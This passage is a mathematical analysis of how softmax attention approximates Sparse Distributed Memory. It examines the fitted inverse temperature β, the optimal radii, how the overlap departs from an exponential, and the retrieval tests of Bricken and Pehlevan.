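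The normal curves introduce almost as much error. They approximate binomial coefficients well near the peak, but a radius of 11 bits out of 64 is more than five standard deviations from it. They therefore overestimate the largest term by a factor of about 3 at a distance of 2 bits and 6 at 10 bits, so the estimate declines too slowly. Dropping the smaller terms has very little effect on the rate of decline here, because the largest term makes up about 70 percent of the overlap at both distances.

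The formula remains inaccurate at a higher dimension. For Kanerva's 1,000-bit memory with a radius of 451, it gives a β of 2.4, but the exact overlaps at distances between 10 and 100 bits decline at a rate equivalent to a β of 5.7. The normal curves are accurate in this case, but the formula approximates the whole sum by its largest term, which is only about 6 percent of the overlap at 10 bits and 4 percent at 100.

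*Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument for the exponential. The number of addresses within a given Hamming distance of a query follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal in high dimensions, and the paper describes the tails of a normal distribution as decaying exponentially. It concludes that an exponential can "heuristically replace" SDM's threshold. This argument makes an exponential plausible but does not establish one. Normal tails fall faster than any exponential. Also, the paper's count of addresses shrinks because the radius shrinks, whereas the overlap in SDM shrinks because the pattern gets farther from the query while the radius stays fixed.

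The evidence that SDM's weights are close to softmax is therefore mainly numerical. Bricken and Pehlevan check their derived exponential only at distances below n/10. To match attention to SDM, they fit β to the exact overlaps rather than using the derived value, then compare the resulting weights and test both methods on retrieval. The match only needs some value of β to work, so the weak derivation doesn't refute it. But the derived formula is not a reliable way to convert a radius into an inverse temperature.

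### Sparse distributed memory on a sphere

Bricken and Pehlevan also define a version of SDM that needs no conversion to bits. Its queries, patterns and neurons are all n-dimensional vectors of length 1. It writes each pattern to every neuron whose cosine similarity with the pattern is at least 1 − 2d/n, which corresponds to a Hamming distance of at most d. A query reads from neurons by the same rule.

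The neurons within reach of a vector fill a cap on the sphere, like the region north of a certain latitude on a globe. The overlap is the surface area two caps share. Engelberts, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this shared region a spherical wedge in *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving*. If the neurons cover the sphere evenly, a pattern's weight is proportional to this area. Bricken and Pehlevan compute the area with an exact but complicated integral from a 2017 technical report by Lee and Kim, and do not try to derive an exponential from it.

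A simpler estimate comes from research on the best-match problem, which now usually goes by the name of nearest-neighbour search. Laarhoven (2015), in *Tradeoffs for nearest neighbors on the sphere*, analyses a method that scatters centre points over a sphere and files each stored vector under all the centres close to it. A query then looks through the files of the centres close to the query. This is very similar to writing to and reading from neurons, except that each centre keeps a list of separate vectors instead of adding them together. The chance that a query finds a particular vector depends on the area that their caps share. If both caps have the same threshold α = 1 − 2d/n, Laarhoven's estimate of that area, as a fraction of the whole sphere, becomes

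(1 − 2α²/(1 + ρ))^(n/2)

apart from factors that grow or shrink only as a power of n. The logarithm of this expression is a curve in ρ, not a straight line, so the continuous overlap is not exactly exponential either.

At ρ = 1, the slope of that logarithm is nα²/(4(1 − α²)). Bricken and Pehlevan's formula for binary SDM is β = nα²/4 in the same notation, so the two differ only by the factor 1 − α². For n = 64 and d = 11, the estimate for caps gives 12.1, which is much closer to the value from the exact binary overlaps than the 6.9 from Bricken and Pehlevan's formula. In Kanerva's 1,000-bit setting, however, α² is only about 0.01 and both expressions give 2.4. The factors that Laarhoven's estimate leaves out evidently matter there.

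The continuous overlap also extends to greater distances than the binary one. Two caps overlap until the angle between their centres is twice the angle from a cap's centre to its edge. We can convert that angle back to bits to compare the two versions.

| Radius d, with n = 64 | Largest distance with a binary overlap | Distance at which the continuous overlap ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 18.4 |
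| 11 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 15 | 30 | 45.9 |

Bricken and Pehlevan attribute the difference to the curvature of the sphere. It can also be understood by placing a neuron halfway between two binary vectors that are 22 bits apart. A binary neuron must match one vector or the other at each of the 22 positions where they differ, so it is at least 11 bits from both. A neuron on the sphere can have a zero at each of those positions instead. Its cosine with each vector is then √(42/64), or 0.81, which corresponds to a distance of only about 6 bits. If the radius is 11, this neuron is well inside both caps, whereas the binary neuron is at the edge of both neighbourhoods.

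With a radius of 11, the continuous version therefore gives a tiny positive weight, rather than zero, to a typical unrelated pattern 32 bits from the query. This is closer to softmax, although softmax gives such distant patterns far more weight. The difference between the binary and continuous versions matters more with a radius of 5. A query 12 bits from its target then shares no neurons with it in binary SDM, but still shares some on the sphere if there are enough neurons for some to fall in the small area where the caps overlap.

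That condition is harder to meet on the sphere, because the same d covers a smaller fraction of the space. With n = 64 and d = 11, the fraction covered by a cap is about one thirtieth of that covered by a binary neighbourhood. This factor cancels from the weights when neurons are unlimited, as c₃ did. Bricken and Pehlevan note that when neurons are scarce, the smaller overlaps make the continuous weights less precise.

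Later work on SDM has kept the continuous form. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) places its neurons at random on the sphere and activates them with a cosine threshold. To turn the output into a valid address for another read, it offers the option of scaling the output back to length 1 instead of using a majority rule.

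## Fitting the inverse temperature

To find β for a given SDM, Bricken and Pehlevan compute the exact overlaps for its dimension and radius and fit a straight line to their logarithms.

### The regression

The line has the form

ln I(d_v) ≈ ln c₃ + βρ

Each Hamming distance d_v gives one point, with the cosine ρ = 1 − 2d_v/n on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the overlap on the vertical axis. The least-squares line through these points has slope β and intercept log c₃, where c₃ cancels from the weights. The calculation uses no stored patterns or trained models, so the fitted β depends only on n, d and the range of distances in the fit.

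Bricken and Pehlevan fit the line only to distances smaller than d, so that it is most accurate for the patterns that get the most weight. Without this cutoff, a regression on logarithms would treat all distances alike. An error by a factor of two would count as much at 20 bits as at 0 bits, although with a radius of 11 a pattern 20 bits away has only about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of an exact match. Beyond 2d the overlap is zero, so its logarithm is undefined.

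For n = 64 and d = 11, the fit uses the eleven distances from 0 to 10. Except where attributed to Bricken and Pehlevan, the fitted values in this section come from a separate calculation with the exact overlap formula.

| Distance | Cosine | Logarithm of overlap | Fitted line | Fitted overlap ÷ exact overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27.56 | 27.23 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.969 | 26.47 | 26.78 | 1.37 |
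| 2 | 0.938 | 26.47 | 26.33 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 25.60 | 25.88 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 25.60 | 25.43 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 24.75 | 24.98 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 24.75 | 24.53 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.781 | 23.87 | 24.08 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.750 | 23.87 | 23.63 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.719 | 22.91 | 23.18 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 22.91 | 22.73 | 0.83 |

To get the slope, we multiply each cosine's deviation from the mean cosine by the matching logarithm's deviation from its mean, add up the products (1.548) and divide by the sum of the squared cosine deviations (0.1074). This gives the β of 14.4 used in the earlier examples. The line is too high at every odd distance and too low at every even one, because the overlap falls in steps of two bits. Its errors stay below 40 percent, while the overlap shrinks about a hundredfold.

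Bricken and Pehlevan then extend the line to all distances up to 64 bits. Beyond 10 bits, the line extrapolates the trend from nearby patterns and uses no information about distant ones. At 32 bits, the typical distance of an unrelated pattern, it predicts an overlap of about 370,000 addresses, but the exact overlap is zero. They accept the discrepancy because weights at such distances are close to zero under both methods. A single unrelated pattern would get less than a millionth of the softmax weight of an exact match.

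### How the range of distances changes β

The fitted β depends noticeably on the distance at which the fit stops, whereas an exactly exponential overlap would give the same β for any set of distances.

| Radius | Distances in the fit | β |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 to 4 | 15.3 |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | 14.4 |
| 11 | 0 to 22 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 33.0 |

For each radius, the last row covers every distance at which the overlap is above zero. These longer fits give a larger β because the overlap falls faster as the distance approaches the cutoff.

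Bricken and Pehlevan report a β of 35.5 for a radius of 5, which matches neither value in the table. Their rule of using distances below d should give 28.4. No other range starting at 0 gives 35.5, since a fit to distances 0 and 1 alone gives 60 and every longer range gives between 28.4 and 34.4. The description published with their code identifies the notebook and script that perform the regression but does not specify the distances.

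A small arithmetic error could explain the difference. The slope of a regression is a covariance divided by a variance. Software may compute each by dividing by either the number of points, N, or N − 1, and the slope is correct only if both use the same divisor. If the covariance uses N − 1 and the variance uses N, the slope is too large by a factor of N/(N − 1). For the five distances from 0 to 4, that factor is 5/4, and 28.39 × 5/4 is 35.5. The match is close, but it is the only evidence for this explanation.

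The same mistake would raise β from 14.4 to 15.9 at a radius of 11, where N is 11, but it would not worsen the fit there. In the earlier example with patterns at 0, 2, 4 and 10 bits, softmax with a β of 15.9 gives the exact match a weight of 0.66, which is slightly closer to SDM's 0.672 than the 0.632 from the correct regression. Least squares on logarithms evidently comes close to the β that best matches the weights but does not find it.

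### Why a smaller radius means a larger β

A smaller neighbourhood loses a larger share of its addresses when its centre moves. If a pattern and a query start at the same address and the pattern moves by one bit, the overlap between their neighbourhoods loses only the addresses that were at the edge, exactly d bits from the pattern, and matched it at the bit that changed.

In n = 64 dimensions, most of a neighbourhood of radius d lies at its edge, because there are far more ways to change d bits than to change fewer. An address at the edge agrees with the pattern at n − d of the n positions, so a fraction (n − d)/n of the edge is lost when one bit changes. The share of the neighbourhood at the edge and the share of the edge that is lost are both larger for a smaller radius.

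| Radius | Share of neighbourhood at the edge | Share of the edge lost | Overlap left after one bit | β, fitted below d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.154 | 28.4 |
| 11 | 0.802 | 0.828 | 0.336 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.457 | 9.4 |

A single bit of difference reduces a pattern's weight by 85 percent when the radius is 5, but by just over half when the radius is 15. A memory with a small radius therefore distinguishes sharply between close patterns, as softmax does with a large β.

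### The radius with the best signal-to-noise ratio

Each radius has its own β, so the match with attention does not determine a single value of β. Bricken and Pehlevan use three radii as reference points, each the best for a different purpose, in a memory with n = 64, r = 2⁶⁴ neurons and m = 1,024 patterns. The number of patterns equals the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-2 can process at once.

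The first radius, 11, maximizes the signal-to-noise ratio at one bit of the output. If we write each bit of a pointer as 1 or −1, the signal is the expected number of copies of the right pointer, and the noise is the standard deviation of the total vote. Let I* be the number of neurons that the query shares with its target, and I′ the number it shares with an unrelated pattern. The copies of unrelated pointers cancel on average but add to the variance. Treating the counts as Poisson gives

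signal-to-noise ratio ≈ E[I*] / √(E[I*] + (m − 1)(E[I′] + E[I′]²))

where E means the expected value. This improves on the formula in Kanerva's book, which leaves out the variation in I*.

Now suppose that the query is noise-free, meaning that it equals the target's address. If each neighbourhood covers a fraction p of the space, the query shares pr neurons with its target. Two unrelated neighbourhoods have on average a fraction p² of the space in common, so the query shares p²r neurons with each unrelated pattern. Replacing m − 1 with m, inverting the ratio and squaring it gives

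(noise / signal)² ≈ 1/(pr) + m/r + mp²

The first term comes from chance variation in the number of copies of the right pointer, and it shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. The last term comes from interference by other patterns, and it grows with the neighbourhood. The middle term does not depend on p. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1/(p²r) = 2mp, and therefore

p* = 1/(2mr)^(1/3)

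For the attention setting, 2mr is 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁵, so p* is 2⁻²⁵, or about 2.98 × 10⁻⁸. The radius has to be a whole number, so Bricken and Pehlevan take 11, the smallest radius that covers at least a fraction p* of the space. A radius of 11 covers 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ of the space, while a radius of 10 covers only 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. For a million neurons, 10,000 patterns and 1,000 bits, the same formula gives p* = 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ and a radius of 447, slightly smaller than the 451 in Kanerva's book.

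The formula fits Kanerva's memory better than it fits attention. Its first term exists because neurons at random addresses cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. The comparison with attention assumes a neuron at every one of the 2⁶⁴ addresses, so the counts do not vary and only interference remains. A noise-free query would then do best with a radius of 0, reading the one neuron at its own address. The optimum of 11 applies to 2⁶⁴ neurons placed at random.

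### The radii for capacity and for noisy queries

The second radius, 5, maximizes the number of patterns that the memory can store while still recalling them reliably from noise-free queries. Bricken and Pehlevan require a 99 percent chance that all 64 bits are right. Each bit then needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least z = 3.6. Solving the formula above for m gives

m ≈ (r/z² − 1/p) / (1 + p²r)

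The exact optimum is a long expression with nested roots, but when r is very large it is practically equal to

p* ≈ (z²/(2r²))^(1/3)

which gives 2.67 × 10⁻¹³, the same value as theirs. This is also what the signal-to-noise formula gives if we replace m with r/z². The best radius for capacity is thus the best signal-to-noise radius for a memory filled to its limit. Here the limit is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ patterns, or one for every 13 possible addresses. The 1,024 patterns in GPT-2's context play no part in it, so the β of 28.4 or 35.5 has little to do with a memory of that size.

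The third radius, 15, maximizes the critical distance, which is the largest perturbation from which repeated reads still bring a query back to its target. To find this distance, Bricken and Pehlevan convert the signal-to-noise ratio at each distance into the probability that an output bit is correct. Multiplying the probability of an error by n gives the expected distance from the target after one read.

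In Kanerva's 1,000-bit memory, with a radius of 451 and 10,000 patterns, a query 100 bits from its target has a ratio of about 1.87, which makes 97 percent of the bits right and leaves the result 31 bits from the target. A query 200 bits away has a ratio of 0.68, and its result is about 249 bits away, farther than the query was. The critical distance is therefore between 100 and 200 bits. Repeating the calculation for many radii shows which one tolerates the most noise.

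| Radius | What it maximizes | Query | Fraction of space covered | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Number of patterns stored | Noise-free | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 28.4 |
| 11 | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise-free | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.4 |
| 15 | Critical distance | Noisy | 1.22 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 |

Bricken and Pehlevan print the fraction for radius 15 as 1.22 × 10⁻⁸. The exponent must be a mistake, because a radius of 15 covers 2.25 × 10¹⁴ of the 1.84 × 10¹⁹ addresses, a fraction of 1.22 × 10⁻⁵. The printed value is also smaller than their fraction for radius 11, which is impossible for a larger neighbourhood. The mistake affects their discussion, where they describe the two fractions as having the same order of magnitude, although the larger neighbourhood contains about 240 times as many addresses. The mistake does not affect the radius or its β.

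In Kanerva's 1,000-bit setting, the best radii for the three purposes are 444, 447 and 448, so the purposes hardly conflict. With 64 bits and 2⁶⁴ neurons, β varies by a factor of three across the three purposes. A trained model's β could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range and still be close to one of the reference points.

### More patterns call for a larger β

The best fraction p* shrinks as the memory fills up, because more patterns cause more interference. Storing eight times as many patterns halves p*. A smaller fraction means a smaller radius and so a larger β. For noise-free queries and 2⁶⁴ neurons, the signal-to-noise formula gives the following optimal radii.

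| Number of patterns | Best radius | β, fitted below d |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 210 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 210 to 27,000 | 11 | 14.4 |
| 27,000 to 4.9 million | 10 | 16.6 |
| 4.9 million to 1.3 billion | 9 | 17.8 |

From each row to the next, the number of patterns m grows by a factor of roughly 100 or 200, but β rises by only 1 or 2. So β grows roughly with the logarithm of m, by about 0.7 for every tenfold increase in m. This is because log(1/p*) rises a third as much as log m, and β rises slightly less than log(1/p*) over this range of radii.

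Softmax also needs a larger β as patterns accumulate because every unrelated pattern gets a little weight, and the total grows with their number. In 64 dimensions, an exact match outweighs 1,023 random patterns combined only if β is above about 7.4. In research on transformers, *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* (2024) proves that softmax at a fixed nonzero temperature cannot stay sharp as the number of items grows, where "sharp" means that the output depends on only a constant number of inputs. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026) show that softmax attention can imitate hard attention, which puts all its weight on a subset of positions, if the temperature suits the smallest gap between the top score and the others.

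SDM's best β grows too slowly with m to solve this problem for softmax. For an exact match to get more weight than all the random patterns combined, β has to rise by at least 2.3 for every tenfold increase in m, more than three times the rate in the table. With 1,024 patterns, SDM's best β is 14.4, well above the 7.4 that softmax needs. From about 2 million patterns, however, softmax with SDM's best β gives most of the weight to unrelated patterns, while SDM still gives them only a small share.

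### What the reference radii assume

All three radii assume random patterns, so Bricken and Pehlevan treat them only as rough reference points. A transformer learns its keys, and in GPT-2 more than half of them have a negative cosine with the query. Bricken and Pehlevan argue from this that far fewer than 1,024 patterns compete. The best radius is larger when there are fewer patterns. For 512 or fewer, the best radius for critical distance is between 16 and 22, which would make β smaller than 9.4.

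The radii of 5 and 11 also assume noise-free queries, which transformers rarely have. Many models train with dropout, which randomly sets some components to zero, and they must handle text that differs from their training data. Bricken and Pehlevan therefore expect attention to resemble an SDM with a radius closer to 15.

Real patterns also form clusters, so the best radius can vary between queries. Bricken and Pehlevan cite a 1988 result by James Keeler that SDM can handle correlated patterns if its neurons lie where the patterns are dense and the radius adjusts so that every query activates the same number of neurons. There, a query in a crowded region has a smaller radius and needs a larger β than one in an empty region. A single fitted β cannot match both. Ordinary attention could vary its effective β through the length of the query vector, but query-key normalization removes differences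 in length.

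## Where the overlap stops being exponential

If the overlap were exactly exponential, plotting its logarithm against cosine similarity would give a straight line with slope β. The actual plot is curved, so its slope, the local β, changes with distance. Comparing the local β with the fitted β shows where softmax weights depart from SDM's and in which direction. Bricken and Pehlevan "expect the exponential behavior to break at some point", but they do not measure how the slope changes. We calculated the figures below, except those attributed to a source.

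### The local β at each distance

With 64-bit addresses and a radius of 11, the overlap falls only at every second bit, so we measure the slope over two-bit intervals, each equal to 1/16 in cosine. Between 0 and 2 bits, the overlap shrinks by a factor of 2.97. The logarithm of 2.97 is 1.09, and dividing that by 1/16 gives a local β of 17.4. The last column below compares the exact overlap with the earlier fitted line, which has a β of 14.4.

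| Interval in bits | Local β | Exact overlap ÷ fitted overlap at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 17.4 | 1.15 |
| 2 to 4 | 13.8 | 1.19 |
| 4 to 6 | 13.6 | 1.25 |
| 6 to 8 | 14.2 | 1.27 |
| 8 to 10 | 15.2 | 1.20 |
| 10 to 12 | 16.6 | 1.05 |
| 12 to 14 | 18.5 | 0.81 |
| 14 to 16 | 21.1 | 0.53 |
| 16 to 18 | 24.7 | 0.28 |
| 18 to 20 | 30.1 | 0.11 |
| 20 to 22 | 40.1 | 0.02 |

The curve starts steeply, is flattest between 4 and 6 bits, and then steepens until the overlap vanishes beyond 22 bits. The fitted β is a fair average over the first 10 bits, the range used for the fit. The fitted line is too high beyond about 13 bits. The true overlap is about half the fitted value at 16 bits and a tenth of it at 20.

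SDM therefore separates distant patterns more sharply than softmax does. Suppose the two patterns closest to a query are 16 and 20 bits away and no others are near. SDM gives them weights of 0.97 and 0.03, while softmax gives them 0.86 and 0.14. The closer pattern gets the most weight in both cases, but softmax gives the farther one over four times as much weight as SDM does.

### Why the slope changes

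The largest term in the overlap formula, which makes up most of the overlap at this radius, explains the whole shape. It counts the neurons that are exactly d bits from both the query and the pattern. Let N = n − d_v be the number of positions where query and pattern agree, and let k = d − d_v/2 be the number of those positions at which such a neuron mismatches both. The term is then C(N, k) · C(d_v, d_v/2) at even distances. Moving the pattern two bits further away lowers N by 2 and k by 1, which multiplies the term by

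4 · (d_v + 1)/(d_v + 2) · k(N − k)/(N(N − 1))

This expression gives a slope of 19.9 for the first interval, where the exact value is 17.4. For every later interval, the slope it gives is within 5 percent of the exact local β.

The fraction (d_v + 1)/(d_v + 2) causes the steep start. To be equally far from both vectors, a neuron has to match the query at half of the differing positions and the pattern at the other half. With two differing positions, 2 of the 4 possible arrangements meet this condition, and with four, 6 of 16 do. The proportion falls from 1 to 1/2 to 3/8 to 5/16 as the number of differing positions goes from 0 to 2 to 4 to 6. The first step therefore removes half of the neurons, the second removes a quarter of those remaining, and the third removes a sixth. By 10 bits, the loss per step is small.

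The curve steepens because k, the number of positions where a neuron can mismatch both vectors, shrinks with distance. A neuron can mismatch each vector at no more than 11 positions, and every two bits of distance between the vectors use up one of those mismatches. When the query and pattern are identical, a neuron at the edge mismatches them at 11 of 64 positions. At a distance of 10 bits, it can mismatch both at only 6 of the 54 positions where they agree, and at 20 bits, at only 1 of 44. With fewer ways to place the remaining mismatches, each step removes a larger share of the neurons. The same process causes the cutoff, because k is zero at 22 bits and the next step multiplies the term by zero.

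Giving close neurons more weight than distant ones does little to make the overlap more exponential. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* weights the neurons within the radius by distance instead of equally. It reports that a linear weighting has a negligible effect on the exponential approximation, and that an exponential weighting reduces to a constant that softmax's normalization removes. This is roughly what we should expect when most of the shared neurons are near the edge of both neighbourhoods, since they are all at about the same distance and get about the same weight.

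### A normal approximation for long vectors

In Kanerva's 1,000-bit memory the largest term is only a few percent of the overlap, so we need another way to understand the curve. Pick a neuron address at random and write its 0s as −1s, along with those of the query and the pattern. The neuron's dot product with the query is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, each 1 or −1. Divided by √n, it is close to a standard normal variable, which we can call U. The dot product with the pattern gives a second such variable, V. The correlation between U and V is ρ, the cosine similarity of the query and the pattern. A neuron is within d bits of the query when U is at least

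t = (n − 2d)/√n

and within d bits of the pattern when V is at least t. As n grows with t held fixed, the overlap as a fraction of all addresses therefore tends to the probability that both variables exceed t.

Kanerva's continuous approximation is this same probability in another form. For a radius of 451, t is 3.10, and a standard normal variable exceeds 3.10 with a probability of 0.000971. Multiplying this by a million neurons gives the 970.8 that Bricken and Pehlevan computed for the approximation at distance 0. At a distance of 500 bits, the two variables are uncorrelated, so squaring the probability before multiplying by a million gives their 0.942.

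The slope of this probability has a simple form. Plackett derived a differential equation for it in 1954, which *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) uses to describe how the joint distribution changes with the correlation. In *The Label Defines the Timescale* (2026), the version for two variables above a common threshold is

slope = exp(−t²/(1 + ρ)) / (2π√(1 − ρ²))

The local β is this slope divided by the probability. As ρ approaches 1, the square root approaches zero and the slope grows without bound, so the steep start occurs with long vectors too.

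Adding up the slope from ρ = 1 downwards shows that the number of shared neurons lost at first grows with the square root of the distance. In Kanerva's memory, by the continuous approximation, one bit of distance removes 83 of the 971 shared neurons, but ten bits remove only 258. The square root arises because each changed bit moves the pattern away from some of the neurons near the edge and towards others. When the radius d is close to n/2, these moves nearly cancel, and a neuron's net change in distance grows like that of a random walk. But slightly more of the moves are outward, and this drift outweighs the random movement after roughly (n/(n − 2d))² bits. That is about 100 bits in Kanerva's memory but only about 2 in the 64-bit memory with a radius of 11, which is why the steep start is so short there.

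For larger distances we need an approximation to the probability. *Dependence Structure of Spatial Extremes Using Threshold Approach* (2012) gives one as a series, in terms of the joint density of the two variables at their thresholds. When both thresholds equal t, that density is exactly Plackett's slope, and the first term of the series makes the probability equal to the slope times (1 + ρ)²/t². Dividing one by the other leaves

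local β ≈ t²/(1 + ρ)²

*A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013) cites results of this kind, all of which require each threshold to be greater than ρ times the other. Equal positive thresholds meet this condition whenever ρ is below 1, but the closer ρ is to 1, the larger t must be for the first term to be accurate.

According to this expression, the local β rises from t²/4 for patterns close to the query to t² for orthogonal ones. The value t²/4 equals (n − 2d)²/(4n), the formula for β that Bricken and Pehlevan derived by Taylor expansion. Their formula thus gives the smallest slope the expression allows and applies it to near matches, where the steep start makes the expression least accurate. This also explains why their β came out so far below the fitted values.

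The second term of the series adds (2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ²) to the local β. This is 2 for orthogonal patterns and 3.3 for a cosine of 0.8, which is substantial when t² is only 9.6. The table compares the first term with the local β from the exact overlaps and from the full normal approximation, using the overlaps that Bricken and Pehlevan list for a radius of 451.

| Distance in bits | Local β, exact overlaps | Local β, normal approximation | t²/(1 + ρ)² at the midpoint |
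|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 to 50 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 to 100 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 to 150 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 150 to 200 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 200 to 300 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 300 to 400 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| 400 to 500 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 7.9 |

The normal approximation reproduces the exact slopes almost perfectly, even though its overlaps are too small. The first term alone is too low throughout and misses the steep start. It gets the direction of the later rise right, but not the size. The local β roughly doubles between 100 and 500 bits, instead of rising fourfold over the whole range.

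No single β fits this curve at both ends. Softmax would need a β of about 5 to match it for patterns 100 and 150 bits away, and nearly 10 for patterns 400 and 500 bits away.

### When the radius is a fixed share of the dimension

If t is held fixed, the radius as a fraction of n approaches 1/2 as the vectors get longer. The 64-bit memory fits this assumption poorly because its radius of 11 is only 17 percent of n. Chou's *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory Is Exponential* studies the case where the radius stays a fixed fraction of n. There, t grows with √n, and the normal approximation fails because the neighbourhoods lie too far out in the tails.

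Chou's aim was to find how many patterns the memory can hold, but the capacity formula contains the rate at which the overlap grows with n. Write x for d_v/n, p for d/n and h for the binary entropy function, which measures in bits how unpredictable a coin with a given bias is. The overlap is then about 2 to the power of

n · [x + (1 − x) · h((p − x/2)/(1 − x))]

apart from factors that grow or shrink only as a power of n. Differentiating this gives

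local β ≈ −(n/4) · ln(4q(1 − q))

where q = k/N is the share of agreeing positions at which an edge neuron mismatches both vectors. This is the earlier step-by-step factor for the largest term, without the fraction that causes the steep start. When q is close to 1/2 it reduces to t²/(1 + ρ)², so the two ways of letting n grow agree where they meet. When q approaches zero it has no upper limit, which reproduces the cutoff.

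For the 64-bit memory, the formula gives slopes of 9.0 at a distance of 0 bits, 15.8 at 11 bits and 32.8 at 19 bits. These are much too low at the shortest distances but within a tenth of the exact slopes from about 9 to 19 bits.

Because of the factor n in front, the steepening persists as vectors get longer if the radius stays the same fraction of the vector length. The local values of β keep the same ratios to one another, but the gaps between them grow with n, and the errors in the weights grow exponentially. Longer vectors bring SDM closer to softmax only if other things change too, such as the range of distances that matter.

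### Whether distant patterns matter

Bricken and Pehlevan give two reasons not to worry about the poor fit at large distances. One is that random vectors are about n/2 bits apart, so distances beyond 2d are exceedingly rare in memories with long vectors and a radius near n/2. This addresses the cutoff in Kanerva's memory, which comes at 902 bits, but not the steepening, which is well under way by 400. Bricken and Pehlevan also acknowledge in a footnote that this argument doesn't apply to the attention setting, which has 64 dimensions.

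For attention, their argument therefore depends on the other reason, that close patterns get nearly all the weight. They support it with plots of the normalized weights, in which SDM's curve and softmax's are both practically zero by the distance at which they diverge. But these plots normalize over one pattern at each distance from 0 to 64 bits, so they always include an exact match and as many patterns 2 bits away as 32 bits away. A real memory may have one pattern near the query and a thousand far from it, or none near it at all.

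We can test the argument on the 64-bit memory with a radius of 11, one target and 1,023 random patterns. The table gives the random patterns' combined share of the total weight, calculated from their average weights.

| Distance from query to target | Share of random patterns in SDM | Share of random patterns in softmax, β = 14.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 39% |
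| 16 | 15% | 79% |
| 20 | 85% | 96% |

The argument holds for a query that matches its target exactly. When the query is 10 bits from its target, a fifth of the softmax weight goes to random patterns that get almost no weight in SDM. At 16 bits, softmax gives most of its weight to the random patterns, while SDM still gives most to the target. The average random pattern then has less than half a percent of the target's softmax weight, but there are over a thousand of them, and together they outweigh the target.

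With long vectors and a smaller β, the other stored patterns take a substantial share of the weight even when the query matches one pattern exactly. A fit to the overlaps for n = 1,000 and a radius of 447 gives a β of about 6.8. An exact match then has e^6.8, or about 900, times the weight of an orthogonal pattern, so against 1,023 orthogonal patterns it gets slightly less than half of the total. In SDM, the query shares 445 neurons with an exact match and 0.2 with an orthogonal pattern, a ratio of more than 2,200, so the match gets about 69 percent. A β of 7.7 would reproduce that ratio but would be too large for most of the distances in between.

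SDM can recall a pattern without giving it most of the weight. In Kanerva's sample memory of 10,000 patterns, the target has less than a fifth of the total weight, and the read succeeds because the copies of other patterns cancel. The same cancellation helps softmax attention. In the example with 1,023 orthogonal patterns, if the values are random vectors of equal length, the contributions of those patterns add up to a vector only about 32 times as long as a single one of them, while the target's contribution is 900 times as long.

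The unrelated values cancel only if they point in different directions. If they share a component, it adds up across all 1,023 of them, and slightly more than half of that component in the output comes from patterns unrelated to the query. The defence therefore holds for random pointers, though not for the reason Bricken and Pehlevan give, and it is weaker for the correlated values of a trained model.

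A large memory also contains unrelated patterns that are not very distant from the query. Lucibello and Mezard (2024), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, consider memories in which the number of patterns grows exponentially with the dimension N. A vector's dot product with any one unrelated pattern is typically of order √N, but among exponentially many patterns, some have dot products of order N, as a true match does. Even with only 1,023 random patterns in 64 dimensions, about two on average fall within 20 bits of any query. At that distance, a softmax fitted to the overlap near the query gives patterns at least ten times too much weight.

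### Beyond the cutoff

Softmax has no cutoff, so it gives some weight to every pattern. In the 64-bit example, almost three quarters of the weight it gives to random patterns goes to those more than 22 bits from the query. These patterns share no neurons with the query, so their SDM weight is exactly zero, which softmax can't match at any β. They therefore account for most of the difference between softmax and SDM in the weight given to random patterns. A larger β would reduce the weight on distant patterns, but it would also exaggerate the differences among close ones.

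The continuous version of SDM keeps some overlap out to 36 bits at this radius, but it does not have softmax's tail either. Laarhoven's estimate for caps on a sphere implies a local β of

t²/((1 + ρ)(1 + ρ − 2t²/n))

which also steepens with distance and becomes infinite where the caps separate. At 32 bits, the continuous overlap is only about 10⁻²¹ of its value for an exact match, while the softmax weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of its value. The continuous weight is positive, but for a memory with any realistic number of neurons it might as well be zero.

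Whether the missing cutoff hurts attention depends on the SDM radius being approximated. At a radius of 11, the softmax tail draws weight away from a distant target. At a radius of 5, binary SDM cannot reach a target 12 bits away, and the read returns nothing if no other pattern is closer. Softmax with the corresponding β of 28.4 completely fails to approximate SDM here, but it still compares patterns by distance and gives the target about 99 percent of the weight against 1,023 random competitors.

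## What retrieval tests found as queries were perturbed

Two memories can weight their patterns differently and still recall the same one. In an appendix to their paper, Bricken and Pehlevan stored sets of patterns, moved queries away from them by growing amounts, and checked whether repeated reads brought each query back to the pattern it started from. SDM and softmax mostly succeeded and failed together, with two exceptions. With 64 dimensions and the smallest radius, softmax retrieved patterns that binary SDM could not. With 1,000 dimensions and a radius of 447, weighting by the true overlaps retrieved patterns that softmax did not.

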